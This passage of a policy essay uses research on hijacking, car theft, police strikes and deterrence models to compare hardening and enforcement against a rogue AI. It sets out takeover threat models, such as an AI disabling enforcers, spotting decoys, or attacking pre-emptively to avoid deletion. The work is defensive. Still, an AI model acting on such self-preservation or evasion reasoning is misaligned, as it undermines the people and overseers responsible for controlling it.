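Nobody has yet had to defend a country against a rogue AI, so the longest record of both kinds of protection comes from human crime. For decades, governments have tried to stop hijackers and thieves by hardening targets and punishing offenders, and a few places have suddenly lost most of their police.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

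In 1969 hijackers tried to seize 39 flights from US airports, more than in any other year. Many of the hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. Over the next few years governments tried both routes. Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, and the United States ordered tighter passenger screening in January 1972. Early in 1973 US airports installed metal detectors, the US government required police officers at the checkpoints, and the two countries each promised to return hijackers or put them on trial. Hijackers made only two attempts on flights from US airports that year.

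In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) analyzed 826 attempts worldwide up to 1985 and estimated how each measure changed the rate of new ones. After Cuba's law, the rate of attempts to reach Cuba was about 34 percent lower. After the early 1973 measures, it fell by a further 62 percent, and the rate for all flights from US airports fell by 80 percent. The 1972 screening order didn't reduce attempts on US flights, perhaps because it was less visible to would-be hijackers than a metal detector.

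Hardening seems to have done more than punishment to reduce hijacking, but their effects are hard to separate. The 1973 measures included a promise to prosecute, and a metal detector with a police officer beside it both keeps a gun off the plane and gets its owner arrested. Once Cuba began to treat hijackers as criminals, the chance that a hijacking to Cuba succeeded fell from 86 to 50 percent. The US aviation authority counted a hijacking as successful only if the hijackers reached their destination and escaped immediate arrest. For a hijacker who wants a new life in Havana, prison there is both a penalty and a failure of the plan, so Cuba's law both lowered p and raised q in the rule p × G > q × S.

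Success also encouraged imitators. In November 1971 a man known as D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an airline and parachuted away, and many similar attempts soon followed. Dugan and colleagues found that several successful hijackings close together raised the rate of new attempts, while failed ones didn't. They cite an earlier estimate by Holden that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two more attempts, on average. This works like the reproduction number of a disease. If half of all attempts succeed, each attempt leads to one more on average, and the series continues. If only 5 percent succeed, each leads to 0.1 more, and the series soon ends. A defense that stops most attacks can therefore also prevent many later attempts.

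The study found no statistically significant effect of the measures on hijackings by terrorists, but it had only 123 such cases, so this is limited evidence that the measures failed against terrorists. After early 1973, hijackings by terrorists fell by an estimated 47 percent and other hijackings by an estimated 63 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Where the terrorists went instead

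Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, did find that metal detectors reduced hijackings in data on international terrorism. They probably disagree with Dugan and colleagues partly because of definitions, since data on international terrorism can include a person who diverts a plane to Cuba to seek political asylum. Their quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988 also show displacement to other kinds of attack. Kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists held hostages in a building all increased after the detectors arrived. Displacement also occurred when the United States fortified its embassies, as terrorists seized fewer buildings but assassinated more people.

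Displacement can make matters worse. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, note that terrorists mainly switched from hijacking to kidnapping, which caused more casualties in the 1970s. Better embassy security moved attacks from embassy grounds to diplomats outside them. Hijackers also learned to get past the detectors. Between 1978 and 1981, some used plastic guns, and others threatened to set fire to bottles of liquid they said was flammable.

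A 2006 systematic review combined five studies of airport security. It found about 6 fewer hijackings in each period but about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime prevention research. The combined effect on terrorism was not statistically significant.

The review undermines the idea that blocking one method of attack reduces the total number of attacks by the same amount, but it isn't a good reason to remove the metal detectors. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than five. Other attacks might have increased in the 1970s even without metal detectors, and we have no way to check. Counting attacks also gives a kidnapping the same weight as the loss of a full airliner.

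Punishment did no better against terrorism. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya in retaliation for the bombing of a Berlin discotheque that it accused the Libyan government of supporting. Enders and Sandler found that the raid and two tougher laws from 1984 had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. In the short term the raid seems to have backfired. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that attacks on American and British targets rose sharply for three months, then returned to their earlier average within about a year. (Some of the planes had taken off from Britain.) This is only one raid, and it punished a sponsor of terrorists rather than the terrorists. Still, a penalty that angers the target's sympathizers can cause more violations than it deters.

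### Car theft and hidden protection

Car theft gives better evidence, because thefts are common and some cars get a new device while others don't. An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without its own key, so a thief can't hot-wire it. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, compared Dutch theft rates for cars of the same model built before and after the device became standard, using 24 models and data from 1995 to 2008.

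Thieves stole the protected cars about 72 percent less often. They stole older cars without immobilisers about 26 percent more often, though that estimate is imprecise. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the published version of the study, estimates that car theft fell by 40 percent overall after allowing for displacement. Preventing one theft meant fitting immobilisers to 34 cars at 50 euros each, for a total cost of 1,700 euros. Motorcycle theft was already falling and kept falling, so thieves don't seem to have switched to motorcycles.

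So most of the prevented thefts didn't just happen to somebody else. The displacement that did occur was temporary, because owners gradually scrapped the older cars. Thieves needed about ten years to find a way to get around the device by reprogramming a car's electronics to start without the original key. Until then, they mostly had to steal the key or take the car away on a truck.

Lojack, an American radio transmitter hidden in a car, is closer to enforcement. Police switch it on remotely after a theft and follow the signal. It doesn't make the car harder to steal. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) summarizes a study by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, who estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year. Owners got back 95 percent of stolen cars with the device, compared with about 60 percent of all stolen cars, and arrests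 were three times as common. In Los Angeles the signals led police to 53 workshops where thieves took cars apart to sell the parts. Other crimes didn't noticeably change.

Hidden trackers can also protect cars that don't have them, because thieves can't tell which cars to avoid. Suppose a thief makes $1,000 from an ordinary stolen car, but is arrested if the car has a tracker, which costs him the equivalent of $12,000. One car in ten has a tracker. If a sticker marks those cars, he steals one of the others and makes $1,000, so the trackers protect only their owners. If nothing marks them, he has a 90 percent chance of making $1,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing $12,000. He loses $300 per theft on average, so he is better off not stealing any car in the city.

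This works only if thieves know that some cars have trackers, and if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of $5,000 instead, the thief would still make $400 on average, so he would keep stealing.

The immobiliser is a lock, whereas Lojack brings the police, and the two also differ in visibility. Evidence from Mexico helps to separate the effect of visibility, because Ford advertised that it had put Lojack in certain new models in four states. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. But thieves stole about 22 more cars of the same models in states without Lojack, so 18 percent of the reduction moved elsewhere, even though the same device had protected everybody in American cities.

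When a device is hidden, its buyer gets little of the benefit. In the American study, less than 10 percent of the benefit of a Lojack went to its owner or the owner's insurer. People will therefore buy too few hidden devices unless somebody subsidizes or requires them. They have a stronger motive to buy visible devices, even ones that mainly send thieves to other victims.

### When the police disappear

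In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. The unarmed watch corps that replaced it could do little unless it caught somebody in the act. *General Prevention* (Andenaes, 1952) describes the effect on crime, drawing on a book by the head of the Copenhagen prosecutor's office at the time. Copenhagen had ten reported robberies in all of 1939 and, under wartime conditions, about ten a month by 1943. After the arrests the number quickly passed 100 a month and kept rising. Insurance payments for theft rose at least tenfold.

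Courts gave much harsher sentences to the few criminals who reached them, but this didn't stop the increase. A likely reason is that if the chance of punishment falls to a tenth of what it was, the penalty has to be ten times as large to keep the expected punishment the same.

Embezzlement and fraud didn't noticeably increase. Victims of these crimes usually know who did it, so offenders couldn't count on staying unidentified. Sexual offenses didn't seem to rise much in those months either, though ScienceNordic's *Sexual offences increased in Denmark during the Second World War* reports that they rose by almost 50 percent over the whole occupation. The war was changing crime in other ways too, so the missing police may not explain all of the increase in robbery. But robbery took about four years of war to reach ten a month, then rose tenfold within months of the arrests.

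Police strikes in Brazil are a cleaner test because researchers can compare a state on strike with its neighbors day by day. *Less Policing, More Violence* (Guerra, 2022) covers two strikes by the Military Police, who patrol the streets. One lasted six days in Ceará and the other lasted 12 days in Bahia.

| Crime | Ceará, about 70% fewer officers | Bahia, about 30% fewer officers |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | +147% | +77% |
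| Robbery | +214% | +42% |
| Car robbery | +533% | +94% |
| Theft | No clear change | −16% |
| Car theft | No clear change | No clear change |
| Sexual assault | No clear change | No clear change |

Carjacking at gunpoint became far more common, but theft of parked cars did not. Patrols probably deter parked-car thieves less, because few people see the theft happen. A robber is seen by the driver and needs time to get away. Some victims of minor theft may also not have bothered to report it during a strike.

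Other studies also found that killings increase, but their estimates differ. Aziani (2022), in *What happens when the police go on strike?*, examined another strike in Ceará. It took place in February 2020 and roughly halved the police presence, even after soldiers arrived to help. He estimated that homicides were 110 to 250 percent above the expected number. Mancha (2022), in *When the State steps down*, looked at 29 Military Police strikes across Brazil and found homicides 45 percent above average. Cardoso and Resende (2018) found an increase of only 16 percent, but Mancha points out that they used monthly figures. Most strikes last less than a week, so those figures mix strike days with ordinary ones.

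*Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (Pfuhl, 1983) examined strikes in 11 US cities and found no significant effect on burglary, robbery, theft or car theft. Supervisors, reserves and state police often filled in for the strikers, so those cities may never have been almost without police, as Copenhagen and Ceará were. If that is the explanation, enforcement can weaken a fair amount before crime rises much. That would fit the cliff in punishment, where deterrence holds until the risk of being punished drops below what the crime is worth. But Bahia lost only about a third of its patrols and still had far more murders, so the threshold, if there is one, isn't the same everywhere.

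Mancha's data also cover Brazil's detectives, who belong to a separate force, the Civil Police. They went on strike 194 times in the same period, and homicides averaged about the same during those strikes as at other times. Killers seem to have reacted to the absence of officers who might interrupt them, not to a pause in investigations. The comparison is rough, because detectives can catch up on a case after a strike, but it suggests that some of what people call the deterrent effect of police is fear of interdiction, which lowers p.

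### What carries over to AI

Displacement would probably happen with a rogue AI too, and it could be worse. How much displacement occurs depends on whether offenders have another way to get what they want. A hijacker who wanted to live in Cuba had few other ways to get there, and a joyrider who can't start a car may just go home. But a terrorist group that wants attention can take hostages almost anywhere. A rogue AI that wants control is more like the terrorist group, since it could use disease, hacking or bribery.

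An AI might also find ways around a defense much sooner than people have. Hijackers took about five years to get past metal detectors, and car thieves took about ten to beat the immobiliser. An AI could try thousands of variations of an attack on software in a day, though this speed would help it less against an air filter.

Hidden protection has a fairly direct equivalent in computing. Defenders can scatter decoys, such as fake passwords and servers that hold nothing of value, which raise an alarm when anyone uses them. An intruder who can't tell decoys from real targets takes a risk with every target, including those at organizations without decoys. As with Lojack, the benefit would go mostly to others, so governments might have to pay for the decoys. But a much more capable attacker may learn to recognize them, and an alarm helps only if someone who can stop the intruder responds.

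The evidence on deterrence is harder to apply to rogue AI. Human offenders usually have a lot to lose. They fear prison, they have one body, and police who find them can nearly always overpower them. An AI with copies elsewhere may be more like a suicide bomber than a car thief, and the studies of terrorism give little reason to expect threats to work on it.

None of these studies covers a protector weaker than the offenders it faced. Denmark comes closest, because the German army, a stronger power, removed the police, but the ordinary criminals who then took advantage had no part in that. A rogue AI might do both, first disabling the enforcers and then doing whatever they had been preventing.

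Copenhagen also shows the limits of weak hardening. The city's doors had the same locks in October 1944 as in August, yet insurers' payments for theft rose tenfold. An ordinary lock mostly delays a burglar, which helps little if nobody is coming to stop him. With the immobiliser, for years most thieves couldn't start the car however long they had. If the enforcers fail, hardening that only slows attackers will probably fail too, but it may keep working if attackers can't defeat it.

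Most people in Copenhagen and Ceará went on obeying the law without police because they didn't want to rob anyone. Similarly, how well a society of AIs would cope with losing its enforcers depends on what the AIs want. But people differ from one another, and the Danish crime wave spread in stages, with established criminals starting it and weaker characters joining in when they saw crimes go unpunished. Copies of one AI might not differ in this way, so thousands of them might all hold back or all attack on the same day.

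The killings in Brazil suggest another danger if there are several rogue AIs. Mancha examined Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará, during the 2020 strike. In districts that rival gangs were fighting over, suspected gang members accounted for about 70 percent of the increase in deaths. The gangs had used the absence of the police to attack each other. AIs that had been deterred by an enforcer might also attack each other once it was gone. People might benefit if the AIs weakened one another, but people would also depend on the power stations and networks that the AIs were fighting over.

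## How hardening and enforcement help or undermine each other

Copenhagen's locks did little without police, but when an enforcer is on the way, a lock can delay an intruder long enough for the enforcer to arrive. Suppose an enforcer has a 20 percent chance each day of noticing and stopping an intrusion. If separated networks and short-lived passwords stretch the attack from one day to ten, the chance of stopping it rises from 20 percent to 89 percent. A badly outmatched enforcer, with a 1 percent chance each day, gains much less and stops only about 10 percent of ten-day attacks.

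### How they help each other

Enforcers can show where hardening has failed. An enforcer that traces an intrusion learns how the attacker got in, and owners can then close that route everywhere. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND's Jackson (2026) says infrastructure operators should be able to work out quickly what happened in an AI incident, and data centers should be able to switch off one customer's AI without shutting down the whole building. Switching off a single AI is hard because a misbehaving program doesn't stand out among the many customers' programs running side by side. People would have to install such switches in advance, like other hardening, but enforcers would be their main users.

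Hardening also makes it safer to have an enforcer. In the earlier example, a country was safer with an enforcer only if the enforcer's chance of being disloyal was below about 27 percent. If manual controls halved the danger from a disloyal enforcer and changed nothing else, that limit would rise to 60 percent. Jackson recommends keeping fallbacks like these, which cost money to maintain, so that people can run infrastructure without AI if they stop trusting it. But infrastructure may be becoming more dependent on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than the country can guard against the risks.

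In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then helping to run Open Philanthropy, treated hardening and enforcement as parts of one job. He imagined a careful company, Magma, that has built powerful AI it can trust, while less careful developers may soon build untrustworthy AI. Magma and an international agency that tracks dangerous projects use the trusted AI for "defense/deterrence/hardening", and Magma keeps improving it to keep it ahead. The agency would turn to drastic measures only if even the best safe AIs couldn't contain the harm. It might then urge governments to suppress dangerous projects by cyberattack or the threat of military force.

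Holding coercion back is sensible, because an unnecessary raid on a foreign data center could start a war, which is much worse than wasting some money on unneeded air filters. But Karnofsky's plan relies on the careful company having the better AI. If people are outmatched, they may not learn that the milder measures have failed until the rogue AI is too strong to coerce.

Some tools serve both hardening and enforcement from the start. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report on biological threats from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends sequencing sewage nationwide and building a library of the traces that genetic engineers leave in an organism. The sequencing gives hospitals an early warning, and investigators might compare the same sequences with the library to work out who made the germ. The report calls denial and punishment "increasingly insufficient" and proposes a cycle in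 which detection, attribution, response and recovery strengthen one another.

### When defenses make a threat less believable

A government that spends heavily on defenses may look as if it doesn't intend to punish anyone. *Denial and Punishment in Deterrence* (Di Lonardo, Kavakli and Tyson) models this with leaders who differ in resolve. A leader who would never retaliate can deter attacks only by making them unprofitable, and so has the strongest reason to invest in defenses. Enemies know this and take the investment as a sign of weak resolve. If it is uncertain how well the defenses will work, investing in them can weaken deterrence.

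For example, suppose an AI thinks a government is equally likely to be resolute or timid, and only a resolute one would punish an attack. It expects resolute governments to invest heavily in hardening 40 percent of the time and timid ones 90 percent. When it sees the investment, its estimate that the government is resolute falls from 50 to 31 percent. Suppose also that the prize is worth 100, the penalty is 110, and an attack would have succeeded half the time before the investment. The AI held back then because it expected to win 50 and lose 55. Now it expects to lose only 34. It still holds back if the new defenses cut its chance of success to 30 percent, but if they cut it only to 40 percent, it attacks, even though the country is better defended than before.

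This could happen with human governments, which may hesitate to shut down an AI that their economy relies on. It is less of a problem for an AI enforcer that punishes automatically, if the rogue AI knows this. Most hardening also reveals little about resolve, since resolute governments also need protection from flu and ordinary hackers. If resolute and irresolute governments are equally likely to buy filters, the AI learns nothing about a government's resolve from the purchase. A hopelessly outmatched government has even less credibility to lose by hardening, because its threats weren't believable in the first place.

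Alarms can also backfire by making a defender less willing to retaliate. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2018) studied a defender who can't be sure which of several attackers struck and is worse off after retaliating against an innocent one. In their model, improving only detection or only identification of the attacker can lead to more attacks, while improving both together reduces them. For example, if a new alarm catches more intrusions but often points to the wrong AI, the defender starts to doubt every accusation and retaliates less. So a company that installs thousands of alarms should also spend money on finding out who set them off.

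### Shields that protect the aggressor

Defenses against unprovoked attack also protect an aggressor from retaliation. This is the central point of *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008), which responds to the missile defenses that the United States began deploying after 2002. In the paper's model, two countries choose between peace and attack in every round, and any attack leads to permanent conflict.

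Suppose peace is worth 10 a round to each country, a surprise attack brings the attacker 30 at once, and the conflict afterwards is worth 7 a round. Both countries value each round 10 percent less than the one before. Lasting peace is worth 100 and an attack is worth 30 + 63 = 93, so neither country attacks. If one country builds a shield that raises its payoff in the conflict from 7 to 8 a round, an attack becomes worth 30 + 72 = 102 to it, and peace breaks down.

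Fear complicates this. A country may attack only because it is afraid the other is about to, and a shield can calm it. If each country is slightly unsure of the other's next move, peace holds in the model only when

(P − F₁)(P − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂)

Here P is the value of lasting peace, F of striking first, W of both striking at once and S of suffering the first strike. The subscripts stand for the two countries. The left side grows with what each would lose by attacking a peaceful neighbor, and the right side grows with what each would lose by staying peaceful when the other attacks. If for both countries P is 100, F is 84 and W − S is 17, the left side is 256 and the right side is 289, so fear leads to war even though both would prefer peace.

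Now one country builds a shield that mainly helps against surprise attacks. Its F rises to 88, its neighbor's falls to 82, and its own W − S drops to 10. The left side becomes 12 × 18 = 216 and the right side 10 × 17 = 170, so peace holds. But the shield reduces fear of only the opening round, and it makes every later round of conflict easier for an aggressor to bear. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore expect shields to do more harm than good when both sides are patient, unless they help far more against surprise attacks than in other fighting.

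People who can keep the power on without AI can shut down a rogue AI without fearing a blackout. But a well-behaved AI might expect people to delete it once they no longer need it, and might attack before the backup systems are ready. A binding promise to store such AIs instead of deleting them could reduce that danger, if the AIs believed it.

Hardening undermines enforcement when it shields a rogue AI, because an enforcer can't punish an AI it can't reach. This can happen by accident. Flawless software would keep a rogue AI out of a hospital's servers, but an AI that had its own servers could run the same software to keep out Vermeer's hunter/killer AI. The rogue AI could spread to fewer servers, but people would find it harder to take back any it already held. This hurts an enforcer that is a better hacker than the rogue AI. An outmatched enforcer would probably have lost anyway, so people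 who expect to be outmatched should harden the software. Karnofsky also suggested chips with features that let others monitor their use or shut them down, which might avoid the problem if people control the shutdown feature.

Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive weapons and star wars*, doubt that nuclear powers could fight forever, since they might destroy each other in the first round. Their model replaces permanent conflict with one harsh round of punishment. If both countries have equally good shields, peace is exactly as stable as with none, because the shields reduce the gain from striking first and the loss from punishment by the same proportion. If each shield stops half of every attack, both fall to a quarter, partly because each side also builds fewer weapons. Peace becomes less stable if only one country has a shield or one shield is better, and people and AIs are so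 different that their shields would be equally good only by coincidence.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel prefer alliances in which an outsider helps a country only if somebody else attacks it first. Such a promise reduces fear without making aggression more attractive. An AI enforcer could act as this kind of ally, defending people against AIs and perhaps also protecting well-behaved AIs from unjustified deletion. Hardened defenses can't do this, because they protect their owner no matter who attacked first. But the ally has to know who attacked first, and if it doesn't, the alliance is no better than hardened defenses. The officials in RAND's crisis exercise couldn't at first tell whether their attacker was China, a terrorist group or an AI.

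### What each costs the people it protects

Enforcement can reduce people's privacy and give great power to whoever runs it. In his vulnerable world hypothesis of 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that some future technology may make mass destruction so easy that ordinary policing can't prevent it. One remedy he considered was an extreme form of enforcement, in which everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, computers would monitor the recordings, and officers would stand ready to step in. He recognized that a tyrant could misuse such a system.

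Watching AIs needn't be as intrusive as that, because the largest ones run in a limited number of data centers. But a rogue AI could hide on home computers or pay people to do laboratory work, and an enforcer might have to read private messages to find it. Hardening reduces the need for such surveillance. If clean air and masks can contain an outbreak, the police have less reason to watch every amateur biologist, though they would still have reason to watch some of them because of mirror life. Some hardening also involves watching people, as when DNA suppliers check their customers.

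Hardening mainly takes money and time, and it protects people unevenly. Jackson describes a weakest-link problem that researchers noticed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which companies hesitate to protect themselves because they are connected to others that don't. Suppose a break-in would cost a company 100, the chance of a successful direct attack is 10 percent, and protection against direct attacks costs 6. If the company's suppliers are secure, protection saves 10 on average, so it is worth buying. If there is also a 50 percent chance of a break-in through careless suppliers, protection lowers the total risk only from 55 to 50 percent. That saves 5 on average, which is less than the price, so the company doesn't buy protection and becomes an insecure supplier to its own customers.

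Governments can break this chain by requiring or paying for protection, as the European Union did when it required immobilisers in new cars. Without such help, poorer households and towns stay exposed, and may face more attacks as rogue AIs turn away from better-protected targets. An enforcer that deters an AI from attacking at all protects a village clinic as well as a bank.

### The 2026 case for resilience

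In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and write that it "must become central". They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses beyond aligning AIs and keeping them out of the wrong hands. Hardening suits such a world because it works no matter who the attacker is. They also argue that the speed of human and organizational change, more than AI's capabilities, will limit how fast society changes. But the hospitals and utilities that must install the defenses are among those slow organizations, and a rogue AI can act without the same delays.

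Jackson argues that resilience also gives a country a competitive advantage. He expects "normal AI accidents", a phrase adapted from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. A country that reaches advanced AI first could lose its lead to one that handles accidents better. Suppose the leader gains 100 a year from AI and loses 95 to accidents, netting 5. A rival starts three years later with accident losses 5 percent lower, so it nets 9.75 a year. The rival's total gain passes the leader's a little over six years after the leader started. If the leader instead loses 102 a year to accidents, it has a net loss of 2 a year, while the rival still gains about 3.

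This gives governments that aren't worried about rogue AI a reason to pay for fallbacks and better security. However, Jackson is mostly concerned with accidents well short of a global catastrophe. The measures that are worth their cost for preventing ordinary accidents may not be the ones that would help most against a hostile AI. For example, limiting how many orders an AI can place in an hour prevents an expensive mistake, but it wouldn't stop a hostile AI from starting a plague.

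On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidized access to its cybersecurity AI, along with training and technical support, for people who protect essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the program starts with American services and that OpenAI had faced more scrutiny since the Hugging Face attack in July. Part of the $1 billion is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so its value depends on what OpenAI charges. The program could also leave many utilities relying on one company's models, so a single flaw could affect all of them at once.

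Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has made a much larger commitment of $25 billion to "societal resilience". AI resilience is one of the foundation's three priority programs, and another is on curing diseases, so the money may cover more than resilience. Woollaston also heard from more than 50 experts, who couldn't fully agree on what AI resilience means. For some, it is little more than restoring files that an AI has deleted.

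These sums are small next to spending on AI itself. Jackson puts American investment in developing advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A one-time $1 billion is half a percent of $200 billion, and less than the $1.7 billion it would cost to give every American a reusable mask at the lowest price Snyder-Beattie hopes for. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* makes a similar criticism, that institutions get a tiny fraction of what is spent on making AI more capable.

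Others warn against relying on hardening alone. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) argues that denial is not enough against biological weapons, because an attacker can hide the work inside legitimate science, the effects may appear late, and the culprit may be hard to identify. These are good reasons to look for secret laboratories, but not to rely on punishment, which requires knowing who was responsible. A stronger objection is that hardening leaves attackers free to keep trying, so someone eventually has to stop them.

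### Dividing one budget

Suppose a country has 10 units of money to divide between hardening and enforcers, and an attack is coming whatever it does. (Nakao's advice that weak defenders should choose punishment is about preventing the attack in the first place.) The hardening is physical, so the attacker's intelligence doesn't matter, and with h units it fails with probability 10 / (10 + h). Enforcers with e units fail against an attacker of strength a with probability a / (a + e). A disaster happens only if both fail, which has a probability of

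10 / (10 + h) × a / (a + e)

A slightly stronger attacker has a strength of 12, and a far stronger one has 100. The last column uses a different assumption, that hardening gives way to a stronger attacker just as enforcers do.

| Hardening / enforcers | Disaster, slightly stronger attacker | Disaster, far stronger attacker | Disaster, far stronger attacker that also overcomes hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
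| 10 / 0 | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 6 / 4 | 47% | 60% | 91% |
| 0 / 10 | 55% | 91% | 91% |

The best division against the slightly stronger attacker is 6 and 4. Against the far stronger one, the country should spend everything on hardening, because even 10 units of enforcers would stop only 9 percent of attacks. If the attacker can overcome the hardening too, the division hardly matters. The example leaves out two effects. Hardening gives enforcers more time, which favors a mixture when they are nearly as strong as the attacker. The attacker might also hijack the enforcers, which is a reason against using them when they are much weaker.

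A real country would have to choose before it knew how strong the attacker would be. If it puts everything into hardening and the attacker turns out to be only slightly stronger, the risk of disaster is about 3 percentage points higher than with the 6 and 4 division. If it chooses the 6 and 4 division and the attacker turns out to be far stronger, the risk is about 10 points higher than with hardening alone. So of these two plans, hardening alone is better unless the country is more than about 76 percent sure that the attacker will be only slightly stronger.
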